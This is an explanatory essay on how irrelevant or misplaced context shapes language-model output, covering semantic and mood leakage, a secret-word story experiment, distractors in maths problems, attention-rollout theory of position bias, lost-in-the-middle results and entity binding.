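When a model has only "He likes yellow. He works as a" to go on, "school bus driver" is arguably a reasonable continuation because of how people write. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that cooperative speakers follow a few maxims, listed in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), and one of them is to be relevant. Readers expect relevance, so when they hear that the boss fired the employee who is always late, they infer that the lateness was the reason. Cohen and Kehler point out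 in *Conversational Eliciture* that "the employee who is from Philadelphia" doesn't invite a similar inference.

Readers bring the same expectation to separate sentences. Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, traces the relations between successive sentences to the writer's need to be understood. Course slides from the University of Washington give an example in which John hid Bill's car keys. If the next sentence is "He was drunk", the explanation is obvious. If it is "He likes spinach", the reader has to imagine a more elaborate one. Similarly, if a man likes yellow and his job is unknown, guessing that he drives a school bus would connect his job to the color.

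Language models learn from text by people who mostly write this way, so a good predictor should expect some connection. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves a related result for idealised writers who follow Grice's principles. In principle, one could work out which of their sentences imply which from how likely each sentence is to follow another. However, the proof assumes writers who try to be informative in general, and it leaves for later work the case of writers who stick to a particular question.

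Even a small chance that an earlier detail is relevant can make an odd answer the most likely one. Suppose that one in ten writers who mention yellow and then a job intend a connection, and that half of those choose "school bus driver". That gives the answer a probability of 5 per cent. Suppose the other writers choose jobs as they occur in the population, where the most common job has a share of 3 per cent. That job then has a probability of 2.7 per cent, or slightly more if some of the writers who intend a connection also choose it. "School bus driver" is the best single guess, although about 95 per cent of such texts would continue differently.

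Software that always picks the most probable continuation would then write "school bus driver" every time. This may partly explain why the Llama models leaked most when Gonen and colleagues used that setting. It can't be the whole explanation, because the models also leaked when the software drew tokens at random.

The control prompts show that the word "yellow" caused the answer to change. They can't show that the change was undue, because Gonen and colleagues' definition requires a comparison with natural text. People completing the same sentences would probably also score above 50 per cent, because they would try to make the sentences fit together. The two human judges only compared the models' answers and didn't write their own, so the study doesn't show how far above 50 per cent an ordinary writer would score.

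Some of the examples are much harder to defend than others. People don't eat eucalyptus leaves, so a human writer would give that answer only as a joke. When a user asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes. The user had an obvious reason to mention the pan, unrelated to the colour of the food, but the answer is harmless. When asked for a story about a child named Coral, the model wrote about seashells, crabs and dolphins, as many children's writers would.

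Idioms are a clearer test because the writer doesn't intend the literal meaning. In one prompt, a woman gave a man "the green light" for a project, and he then sent out invitations in an envelope whose colour GPT-3.5 had to fill in. It answered "bright green to match the theme of the project", though the idiom only means permission and gives no reason for the envelope to be green. In another prompt, a woman got cold feet and was later hurt, and the completion placed the injury in her "ankle". People often hurt their ankles, so that answer alone is weak evidence.

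### When the detail belongs to someone else

Models also give these answers when the detail describes a different person, which suggests they are not just guessing what kind of person the text describes. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They wrote 246 prompts in three versions, using pronouns, the same name twice or two different names. With two different names, all nine models tested, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a Leak-Rate above 50 per cent, and four leaked more than they did with the same name twice.

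Chen and colleagues conclude that a concept can steer the text merely by being in the context. Leakage therefore doesn't depend on building a profile of one person, since Henry's taste in animals doesn't help predict Michael's taste in food. It could still come from a guess about the writer. A text that mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food is even stranger than one about a single man, so a reader may look harder for a connection.

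Chen and colleagues ran a version of the same experiment with gender stereotypes. Their prompts described someone who either shopped at a place such as a flower shop or only walked past it, then asked for the person's likely gender. When the person only encountered something stereotypically female, the models answered "female" 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for control prompts such as "Someone was walking down the street". Across all the male and female stereotypes, encountering the thing had 73 per cent as much effect as engaging with it.

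They also measured which pronoun four base models predicted next. Shopping at the place shifted the log-odds towards the stereotyped gender by 0.81 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. Walking past it shifted them by 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. Someone who walks past a flower shop is hardly more likely to be a woman than anyone else on the street. A system that has to judge who a person is therefore shouldn't treat the shop as evidence, even though a novelist might mention it for a reason.

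### Leakage of mood

An irrelevant sentence in the prompt can also affect the tone of the model's answer. Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, call this expression leakage. They wrote 60 openings, such as "Her passion is", and made three prompts from each by putting a positive, neutral or negative sentence before it, for a total of 180. The negative sentence before "Her passion is" was "I lost my keys on the way here." A separate program estimated the sentiment of each answer. They counted a positive or negative prompt as leaking if its answer expressed the added sentiment more strongly than the answer to the opening alone.

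The 12 open models tested, with up to 8 billion weights, leaked in 65 to 77 per cent of cases. Larger models mostly leaked less than smaller ones of the same family, and negative sentences generally had more effect than positive ones. The relevance objection is strong here too. One small Llama model continued "She received an angry phone call. The painting reveals" with "a dark secret about her husband's past", which makes sense as the next line of a story.

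Köprü and colleagues told the instruction-tuned models to ignore any information that wasn't relevant to the request. Leakage fell from 65 to 60 per cent in the 8-billion-weight Llama model, rose from 67 to 71 per cent in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, and stayed the same in two smaller Qwen models. However, the instruction didn't identify the extra sentence as irrelevant, so the models had to work that out. An experiment with secret words removed that uncertainty.

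### A story with a secret word

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word, such as "violin", in a model's system prompt (the instructions that come before a user's first message) and told the model not to mention, refer to or hint at the word. The model then wrote a story of five to eight paragraphs on any subject. They tested 15 secret words, including concrete ones such as "lighthouse", abstract ones such as "patience" and neutral ones such as "invoice".

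A second run of the same model then acted as the guesser. It read two stories with different secrets and had to say which one had, for instance, the secret word "violin". Guessing at random would be right half the time. Some guessers strongly preferred whichever story came first, so Holtzman and West presented every pair in both orders, which cancels such a preference. In another condition, they told the writer to avoid any themes, imagery or word choices that someone could associate with the secret. The table shows how often the guesser was right, in per cent:

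| Writer and guesser | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 |

No story contained its secret word, but the themes often revealed it. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The guesser named Opus's exact secret within 20 attempts in 14 of 30 trials, without a list of words to choose from. Opus also identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 86.7 per cent of the time, so the clues were in the text itself and not just in a model's familiarity with its own habits.

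Holtzman and West also tried a version that said only "Your word is" and the word, with no mention of secrecy. Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the word away in 97 to 100 per cent of trials. The relevance view explains this, since anyone who gives a writer a word and asks for a story probably wants the writer to use it. It can't justify the leakage that remained after an explicit instruction not to hint. The guesser identified Opus's secret words 78 per cent of the time with or without that instruction.

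### Why avoiding a word is not ignoring it

When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid all associations with their secret word, most guessers did worse than chance. Opus, whose secret word was "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives at over ninety miles an hour. The story seemed so unlike patience that a guesser would tend to pick the other option. Anyone who knows this can reverse the guesses and be right 75 per cent of the time for Opus and more than 91 per cent for GPT-5.4. Only DeepSeek's stories came close to hiding the word in this test.

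A model ignores a secret if its stories have the same probabilities whatever the secret is:

$$p(\text{story} \mid \text{secret } x) = p(\text{story} \mid \text{secret } x')$$

This must hold for every story and every pair of secrets. Avoiding the secret breaks this rule, just as hinting at it does. Suppose a model sets 10 per cent of its stories by the sea when it has no secret. If it were given the secret "lighthouse" and ignored it, it would still set 10 per cent there. If it avoided everything to do with lighthouses, the share might fall to zero. A story set by the sea would then rule out "lighthouse", and a story set elsewhere would make that secret slightly more likely.

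Sonnet produced almost exactly this pattern. When it had to avoid a secret's associations, at least 10 of its 15 stories took place in a lighthouse, for secrets as different as "violin" and "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room.

A model told to avoid a word therefore can't ignore it, because following the instruction requires the story to depend on the word. In a transformer, that dependence has to pass through attention. Holtzman and West suggest that this is why models have trouble keeping secrets, but they didn't look inside any model, so their experiment doesn't identify the attention heads involved. The only sure way to keep part of the context from affecting the output is to remove it.

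*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to suppress a concept almost never named it, but their text was still closer in meaning to the concept than text from prompts that didn't contain it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that a model can reveal information about a protected value by systematically avoiding it.

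### Model size, decoys and short jokes

Small models leaked the secret less than large ones. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed no detectable leakage, but the guesser was right 84 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-weight version. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the guesser's success rate rose from 59 per cent at 4 billion weights to between 83 and 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West think that larger models make better use of the system prompt and write more varied stories, which leaves more choices for the secret to influence. Expression leakage mostly fell with size, but Köprü and colleagues tested no model above 8 billion weights and measured tone instead of subject.

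Holtzman and West also tried giving the model a decoy, a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama 4, the guesser's success on the real secret fell to 51 per cent, about chance, while it detected the decoy 71 per cent of the time. Detection of the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points in stories by Opus and DeepSeek, but the decoy didn't help Sonnet. When it works, a decoy moves much of the influence to a word that doesn't matter, but the story still depends on the prompt.

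When the guesser could name any word, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 decoy stories and the decoy in 9, but never both in one story. Holtzman and West take this as a sign that the model writes towards one concept at a time. The evidence is weak, because even if finding the secret and finding the decoy were independent, we would expect both in only one or two stories.

Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, and the guessers were right 46 to 55 per cent of the time, because the models kept telling the same jokes. For 11 of the 15 secrets, Opus joked that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. For the other four, it told the same joke it always told when it had no secret. Longer jokes did reveal something about the secret in several models. A secret can influence the text only where the model has a choice to make, and the instructions for a story leave open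 many choices of setting, character and imagery.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In a mathematics problem, irrelevant words have too much influence if they make the answer wrong. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school problems to create a test called GSM-IC. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example in which Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is 24. The added sentence says that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times Jessica's age, which doesn't change the answer. A language model solved the original problem but failed on the longer one.

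In a 2024 test called GSM-NoOp, Mirzadeh and colleagues added details to school maths problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, and they concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. Treating the added details as relevant is understandable, since school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need. Using them is still a mistake, because the correct answer follows from the rest of the problem.

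Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced the mistake inside Llama 3.3 70B. In one problem they discuss, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, earning $18. Judging by its activations, the model first removes details such as Janet and the ducks, then plans the operations, inserts the numbers and calculates the result. If the problem added that two of the eggs were smaller than usual, a model that planned to subtract those two would calculate correctly but still get the wrong answer, $14.

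Qu and Gomes found that irrelevant clauses caused errors at the planning stage, through a set of attention heads that collect information from the added clause. Some of these heads make the model more likely to choose the wrong plan, and others make it less likely. Strengthening the second group corrected about half of the failures. Removing either group ruined the model's accuracy on problems it could normally solve, so a developer can't fix the failures by deleting these heads.

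Newer models are much harder to distract in this way. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the 100 problems behind Mirzadeh and colleagues' test. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini fell from 98.0 to 96.6 per cent when the sentences were added, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 94.3 to 94.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, fell from 89.3 to 68.3 per cent. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), unnecessary steps in a worked solution did not reduce the accuracy of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

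Part of this robustness may come from testing on easy problems in familiar languages. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on Bengali problems with distracting details. Reasoning models did better than standard models, and Qwen 3-8B did best, but the reasoning models still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) found that errors increased with the number of distractors, and did so faster in problems that needed more steps.

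Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before questions from four difficult tests and had the models answer with little or no reasoning. Accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any test for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4. But on the tenth of questions with the largest drops in MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, the probability of a correct answer fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 26 points for GPT-5.4, after a correction for chance. Improvements on other questions kept the average steady.

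Made-up words have no meaning, so semantic association can't explain this. The affected questions also differed from model to model, with an average correlation between models of zero on MMLU-Pro. A model was somewhat more likely to change its answer if it had been unsure without the extra text, but its uncertainty didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt.

More reasoning reduced the effect. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to work step by step, the loss on its worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a little reasoning, and at a high reasoning setting it made few of the calculation errors that the extra text had caused, though it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

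## Why place in the prompt changes influence

The same sentence can affect a model's answer more in one part of the prompt than in another. Suppose a prompt contains twenty short documents and ends with a question about one of them. A model with a primacy bias does best when the relevant document comes early, and a model with a recency bias does best when it comes just before the question. Many models have both biases, so they make the least use of documents in the middle. Proximity is a separate effect, which depends on how close two details are to each other. If a prompt lists what several people drink and asks what Ann drinks, a model may name the drink of the person listed next to her. Recency bias can also make a model favor the last label in a set of examples, and an option's position in a list of answers has separate effects on whether the model chooses it.

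### Three tokens and two layers

Primacy, recency and a weak middle can all arise from stacking layers of attention, even if every token is equally relevant. Take a prompt of three tokens and assume that each position divides its attention equally among the tokens it can read. Because of the causal mask, position 1 reads only itself, position 2 reads two tokens and position 3 reads all three. In this matrix, each row is a position and each column shows how much that position takes from one of the tokens:

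$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The model predicts the next token from the last position, so the bottom row is the one to watch. After one layer, the last position has drawn equally on all three tokens. In the second layer it again reads the three positions equally, but their contents have changed. Position 2, for example, now holds an even mixture of tokens 1 and 2. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the shares after both layers:

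$$A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 3/4 & 1/4 & 0 \\ 11/18 & 5/18 & 2/18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom row is now 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Information from token 1 can reach the last position through any of the three positions, but information from token 3 can reach it only through its own. The mask alone therefore gives earlier tokens more influence, an effect called primacy.

A real transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the old vector survives. To include this, suppose that each new vector is half the old vector and half the attention output. With $I$ as the identity matrix, one layer is then

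$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}I + \tfrac{1}{2}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/4 & 3/4 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and two layers are

$$R^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 7/16 & 9/16 & 0 \\ 23/72 & 17/72 & 32/72 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the last position, the first, middle and last tokens have shares of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token has the least influence. The last token's share is higher because its position keeps much of its own content. The extra routes raise the first token's share, and both effects are weaker for the middle token.

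Each token's share of the influence depends on the number of layers. With four layers of this kind, the shares from first token to last are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20, and the last token's share has become the smallest. With ten layers, they are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

### From three tokens to real models

Researchers call this way of multiplying attention through the layers attention rollout. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that attention without a residual stream always moves towards the first token as layers are added, provided the weights stay within bounds. After $t$ layers, the share of the token at position $j$ is at most

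$$C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are positive constants smaller than one. The share shrinks exponentially for every token except the first. The proof relies on the softmax, which always gives some weight to every token a position can read. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because information still passes along from window to window.

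Trained models don't collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the difference by letting the strength of attention vary from layer to layer:

$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A_t$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share of layer $t$'s result that comes from attention. It was one half throughout the three-token example. Under mild assumptions about the attention patterns, they prove that three factors shift where the influence on the last position comes from. The causal mask shifts it towards the beginning of the prompt with every added layer. A stronger residual path (a smaller $\lambda_t$) and a position encoding that favours recent tokens both shift it towards the end.

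Influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ over all layers grows without limit as layers are added. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some influence. With a constant value of one half, the sum is unlimited and influence collapses, as the ten-layer example suggests. If the value halved with each layer, the sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … would never exceed 1, and the last token would keep a share of the influence however deep the model was. This result also requires bounded weights, and it applies in the limit of infinitely many layers, which no real model reaches.

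Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared the theory with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion weights. They tested each model on 256-token prompts from three collections of text, giving 30 settings. They estimated each $\lambda_t$ from how much the attention output changed the size of the residual stream. Separately, they measured each prompt token's influence by how strongly a small change in its starting vector affected the probability of the predicted next token.

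The measured influence was often U-shaped, high at both ends and low in between. To compare it with the predictions, the researchers calculated how far influence would have to move, on average, to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. The distance was 0.62 for rollout with attention alone and 0.60 with a fixed value of one half. With the estimated values, it was 0.09, and it stayed between 0.04 and 0.16 in prompts of 2,048 tokens. Measuring influence by blanking out tokens gave similar results.

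They also used the theory to predict how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change if every attention output were multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2. In tests on six models, all 24 predictions had the right direction, although the effects were usually smaller than predicted and four were too small to distinguish from zero. This is better evidence for the theory than the match between profiles, because the predictions used only measurements from the unmodified models.

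### Position encodings and attention sinks

The simplest encoding that favours recent tokens is ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. In a single layer, the nearest tokens gain the most. Over many layers, the penalty competes with the mask's pull towards the beginning. Wu and colleagues show that, without a residual stream, the largest total share goes to a token at a distance of about

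$$x^* = \frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

where $t$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the penalty per token. If $m$ is 0.1, ten layers put the peak about 95 tokens back and twenty layers put it about 190 tokens back.

Many current models, including Qwen and Llama, use rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, one pair contributes

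$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\big(\phi + (i-j)\theta\big)$$

to the attention score, before scaling. Here $\phi$ is the angle between the two arrows before turning, and $\theta$ is the turn per token. Only the distance $i-j$ matters, because turning both arrows by the same amount changes nothing.

Each pair turns at its own speed. A typical slow pair turns by about 0.0001 radians per token. If the two arrows start out pointing the same way, the cosine of the angle between them is 0.995 at 1,000 tokens and 0.54 at 10,000. Models tend to rely on the slow pairs, so RoPE usually gives recent tokens an advantage, though a much smaller one than ALiBi does. Faster pairs can turn through a full circle, so their contribution rises and falls with distance.

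The theory may also explain why attention sinks, the nearly empty tokens that collect unused attention, usually form at the very first token. In a causal model, it is the only token that every position can draw on, directly or through others. Wu and colleagues cite two earlier observations that fit this explanation. The sink stays on the first token of the whole text even when each position can read only a window of recent tokens. When all positions can read a whole opening passage, every token in that passage becomes a sink.

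Heavy attention to the first token doesn't show that a model makes good use of the first paragraph, because an attention sink's value vector may be close to zero. For models with RoPE, Herasimchyk and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting attention according to how much each token's value contributed to the output.

### What rollout leaves out

Herasimchyk and colleagues don't model the MLPs or treat the rescaling of activations separately. For the ALiBi models they also ignore the content of the text, and the close match shows that much of the average pattern doesn't depend on it. But we can't infer much about a single prompt from an average over 1,000 texts, because a token in the middle can still dominate if it is a strong match for the attention heads.

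The three forces also do not guarantee that the middle of a prompt has the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example in which position 3 directs 98 per cent of its attention to token 2, and position 2 directs 99 per cent to itself. With a total attention strength of 2 spread over many thin layers, the middle token has the largest share of influence, at 0.84, compared with 0.02 for the first token and 0.14 for the last.

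The explanation also depends on training, because the $\lambda_t$ and the attention patterns used for RoPE both come from trained models. The measurements cover influence on the next word of ordinary text, where the last few words matter a great deal for grammar. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave to future work the separate question of whether a weak influence on the next word makes a model miss a fact in the middle of a long document.

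### Finding a fact in the middle

Liu and colleagues named the "lost in the middle" effect in 2023. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes, they gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In another test, a model had to look up one entry in a long list of keys and values. Accuracy was highest when the information was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. The models included GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3, according to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), and models built for long contexts showed the effect too.

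In 2026, whether models have trouble with facts in the middle of the prompt depends much more on the task. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no such weakness when Claude looked up the one value matching a given drug, target and laboratory test, even when the facts filled 97.5 per cent of its context window. Attention can precisely match an exact combination of names. Passages that are only loosely related to a question may be harder to find.

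*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found severe failures in texts of only about 8,000 tokens. The models had to solve a school mathematics problem placed among other material. With the problem in the middle, a Qwen model solved 4 per cent, MiMo-v2-Flash 22 per cent and Kimi K2.5 40 per cent. Repeating the problem in the middle raised MiMo to 70 per cent and Kimi to 92 per cent but did not help Qwen. Adding a copy at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end.

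The models could solve the problems, so the failures came from where the problems were placed. But the models may have found the problem in the middle and still not treated it as the request to answer, because people usually put their request last. That would be a different failure from failing to find a fact. In texts of 64,000 tokens, the extra copy fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models the study compares, and the other two stayed 10 and 12 points short.

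The beginning and end of a prompt don't have equal influence. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that large models reading natural text usually do better with information near the end, though it also reports a case of the reverse. *Mixing Matters* (2026) compared several kinds of architecture on sets of ten documents. All of them did well with information at the end, but they differed in how well they handled information at the beginning. Changing the prompt's layout could alter the effect of position as much as changing the architecture. Its results are exploratory and come from a small number of models.

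The middle can even be the best place. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test, most models were best at restoring a missing sentence when the gap was in the middle of the document, although accuracy on word and paragraph tasks was lowest there. The study attributes the sentence result to shared words and simple connectors near the gap rather than to a better understanding of the middle.

### What training rewards

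Models may favour the beginning and end of a prompt because doing so helped them during training. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) tested this idea with tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-weight Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns.

One task was to repeat the whole list in any order. All three models learned this almost perfectly and tended to start with the first items. Another task was to repeat only the last one to seven items, which produced a recency bias. When the GPT-2 models were trained on both tasks together, their accuracy on the whole list became U-shaped. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything, but it now started with items from either end.

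Recency is expected here, because training required recent items more often. Primacy is more surprising, because the task of repeating a whole list makes every item equally important. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other designs on that task. A recurrent network, which processes one item at a time without transformer attention, also favoured the beginning. T5, a transformer whose encoder lets each item draw on those before and after it, was equally likely to start anywhere in the list. Primacy therefore seems to come from processing the list in one direction, which fits the role of the mask in the three-token example.

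Disrupting the layers with strong attention sinks removed the tendency to favour the beginning and worsened recall across the whole list, though recall of the last few items hardly changed. Disrupting attention to other positions did only local damage. So in these models, the sinks helped with recalling the whole list and weren't just a place to put unused attention.

Wu and colleagues' experiments fit both explanations, because the architecture makes some biases easier to learn and the training data affects which of them appear. The researchers trained small networks made of attention layers and a classifier to find the matching item among eight and give its label. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere, the networks favoured early positions, and deeper networks favoured them more strongly. A U-shaped bias towards both ends appeared only when the match was always first or last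 during training and the network had a position encoding. With only the causal mask, the network learned to favour the first position but not the last.

Training data can flatten the curve, so the architecture alone does not fix it. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights to find evidence in long texts. These models found the right document almost perfectly at every position tested among twenty. Versions trained on other data got worse as the document moved later, with accuracy falling to about 71 per cent for one Llama version and 40 per cent for one Qwen version. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that a Hunyuan model was especially poor at predicting answers hidden 30 to 80 per cent of the way through a text, and that more training on long texts reduced the problem. Both results are consistent with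 the rollout theory, since training can change both the attention patterns and the strength of each layer's attention.

### How a model ties a property to its owner

A model can use the right part of the prompt and still attach a property to the wrong person, because it may rely too much on which words are near a name. *Sorting through the noise* (2021) found signs that earlier models linked a person mainly with the words after the name. Writers usually put descriptions there, but the words after one name may describe somebody else.

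Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that, for example, place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, naming only the countries. To say where Bob lives, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand and not with France. In a Llama model with 30 billion weights, they found that the activations at a name and at its country contain matching marks, which they call binding IDs. These marks are vectors that the model adds to the content:

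$$z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = g(\text{Thailand}) + b'_2$$

Here $b_2$ and $b'_2$ are the marks for the second pair. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks up the country with the matching mark.

Swapping the two countries' marks made the model answer with the wrong country almost every time, cutting its accuracy from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the names' marks as well restored accuracy to at least 97 per cent, and random vectors of the same size had no effect. Feng and Steinhardt also changed the position signals so that the two countries gradually moved past each other. The model still paired names and countries correctly, but moving a country later made it a somewhat more likely answer, whoever it belonged to, which is a recency effect separate from the binding.

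The marks can be too similar for the model to tell apart. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical marks, the model's accuracy fell towards 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Their main experiments used only two or three pairs, and a longer list could cause more confusion.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of twenty groups and found that models combine three signals. Suppose the list includes "Ann loves pie" and the question is who loves pie. The positional signal records the pie clause's place in the list. The lexical signal identifies the group through the word in the question, "pie". The reflexive signal points directly to the answer, "Ann". The model needs the reflexive signal because the causal mask prevents the vector at "Ann" from containing any information about "pie", which comes later, so the model can't search for a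 name marked with "pie". Asking what Ann loves is easier, because the vector at "pie" can contain information about "Ann".

To separate the signals, they copied activations between prompts that they had arranged so that each signal pointed to a different answer. In a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the positional signal almost completely controlled the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers, and many of the others came from groups close to the indicated place. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the score of group $i$ as

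$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i = i_L] + w_R\,[i = i_R]$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and the weights $w$ set each signal's strength. Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each support a single group. The positional signal is a bell curve with width $\sigma$. A group one place from the peak gets 14 per cent of the peak boost if $\sigma$ is half a place, and 88 per cent if $\sigma$ is two places.

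This formula's predictions scored 0.95 on average for similarity to the model's probabilities, where 1 means identical. Using only the precise positional signal gave a score of 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture of signals in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights.

The blurred positional signal does little harm in most prompts, because the lexical and reflexive signals point to the same group and determine the answer. The model is likely to give a neighbour's property by mistake when those two signals are weak and the group is in the middle of a long list. Inserting 10,000 tokens of filler text between the groups weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why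 models lose information in the middle of long prompts.

Their experiments show what the signals do when they conflict, but don't measure how often models confuse neighbours in everyday use. To count such mistakes, researchers have to record where each wrong answer came from. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to do this for pictures of similar objects in a row. It counts an adjacent misbinding when a model gives an object the colour of the one beside it, and distinguishes these errors from answers that name a colour found nowhere in the row.

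A model's activations can still contain the correct connection when its answer is wrong. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models eight pairs of names and tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one name. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct task from a model's activations. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to study, the classifier found the right task in about 32 per cent of the cases the model got wrong, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among the eight. In another version of the test, shifting the activations towards the classifier's reading raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points in eight models, though it also made some correct answers wrong. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, already answered 97.9 per cent of the original questions correctly.

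Training affects binding as well as position bias. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. They then changed the internal mark for a token's role and checked whether the answer changed to fit. In transformers that had just learned the task, the answer almost never did so when training used 100 different tokens, and nearly always did when it used 500 or more. The transformers trained on fewer tokens relied on a shortcut based on token statistics, although much longer training replaced it. In a separate task about entities and their attributes, whether binding IDs developed again depended on how varied the data was, and even networks without attention showed signs of them.

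### Attention that ignores order

For a set of documents whose order has no meaning, a designer can remove the cause of primacy directly. In the three-token example, let tokens 1 and 2 stand for two documents and token 3 for the question. Token 1 gained its advantage because position 2 could read it but not the other way round. If neither document can read the other, and each layer again keeps half of the old vector, one layer becomes

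$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1/6 & 1/6 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom row of $R^2$ is 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Letting every token read every other token also works, with shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. In both cases the documents have equal influence whichever comes first. The position encoding has to treat them equally too, for instance by numbering each document's tokens from the same starting point. Otherwise it will favour the one nearer the question.

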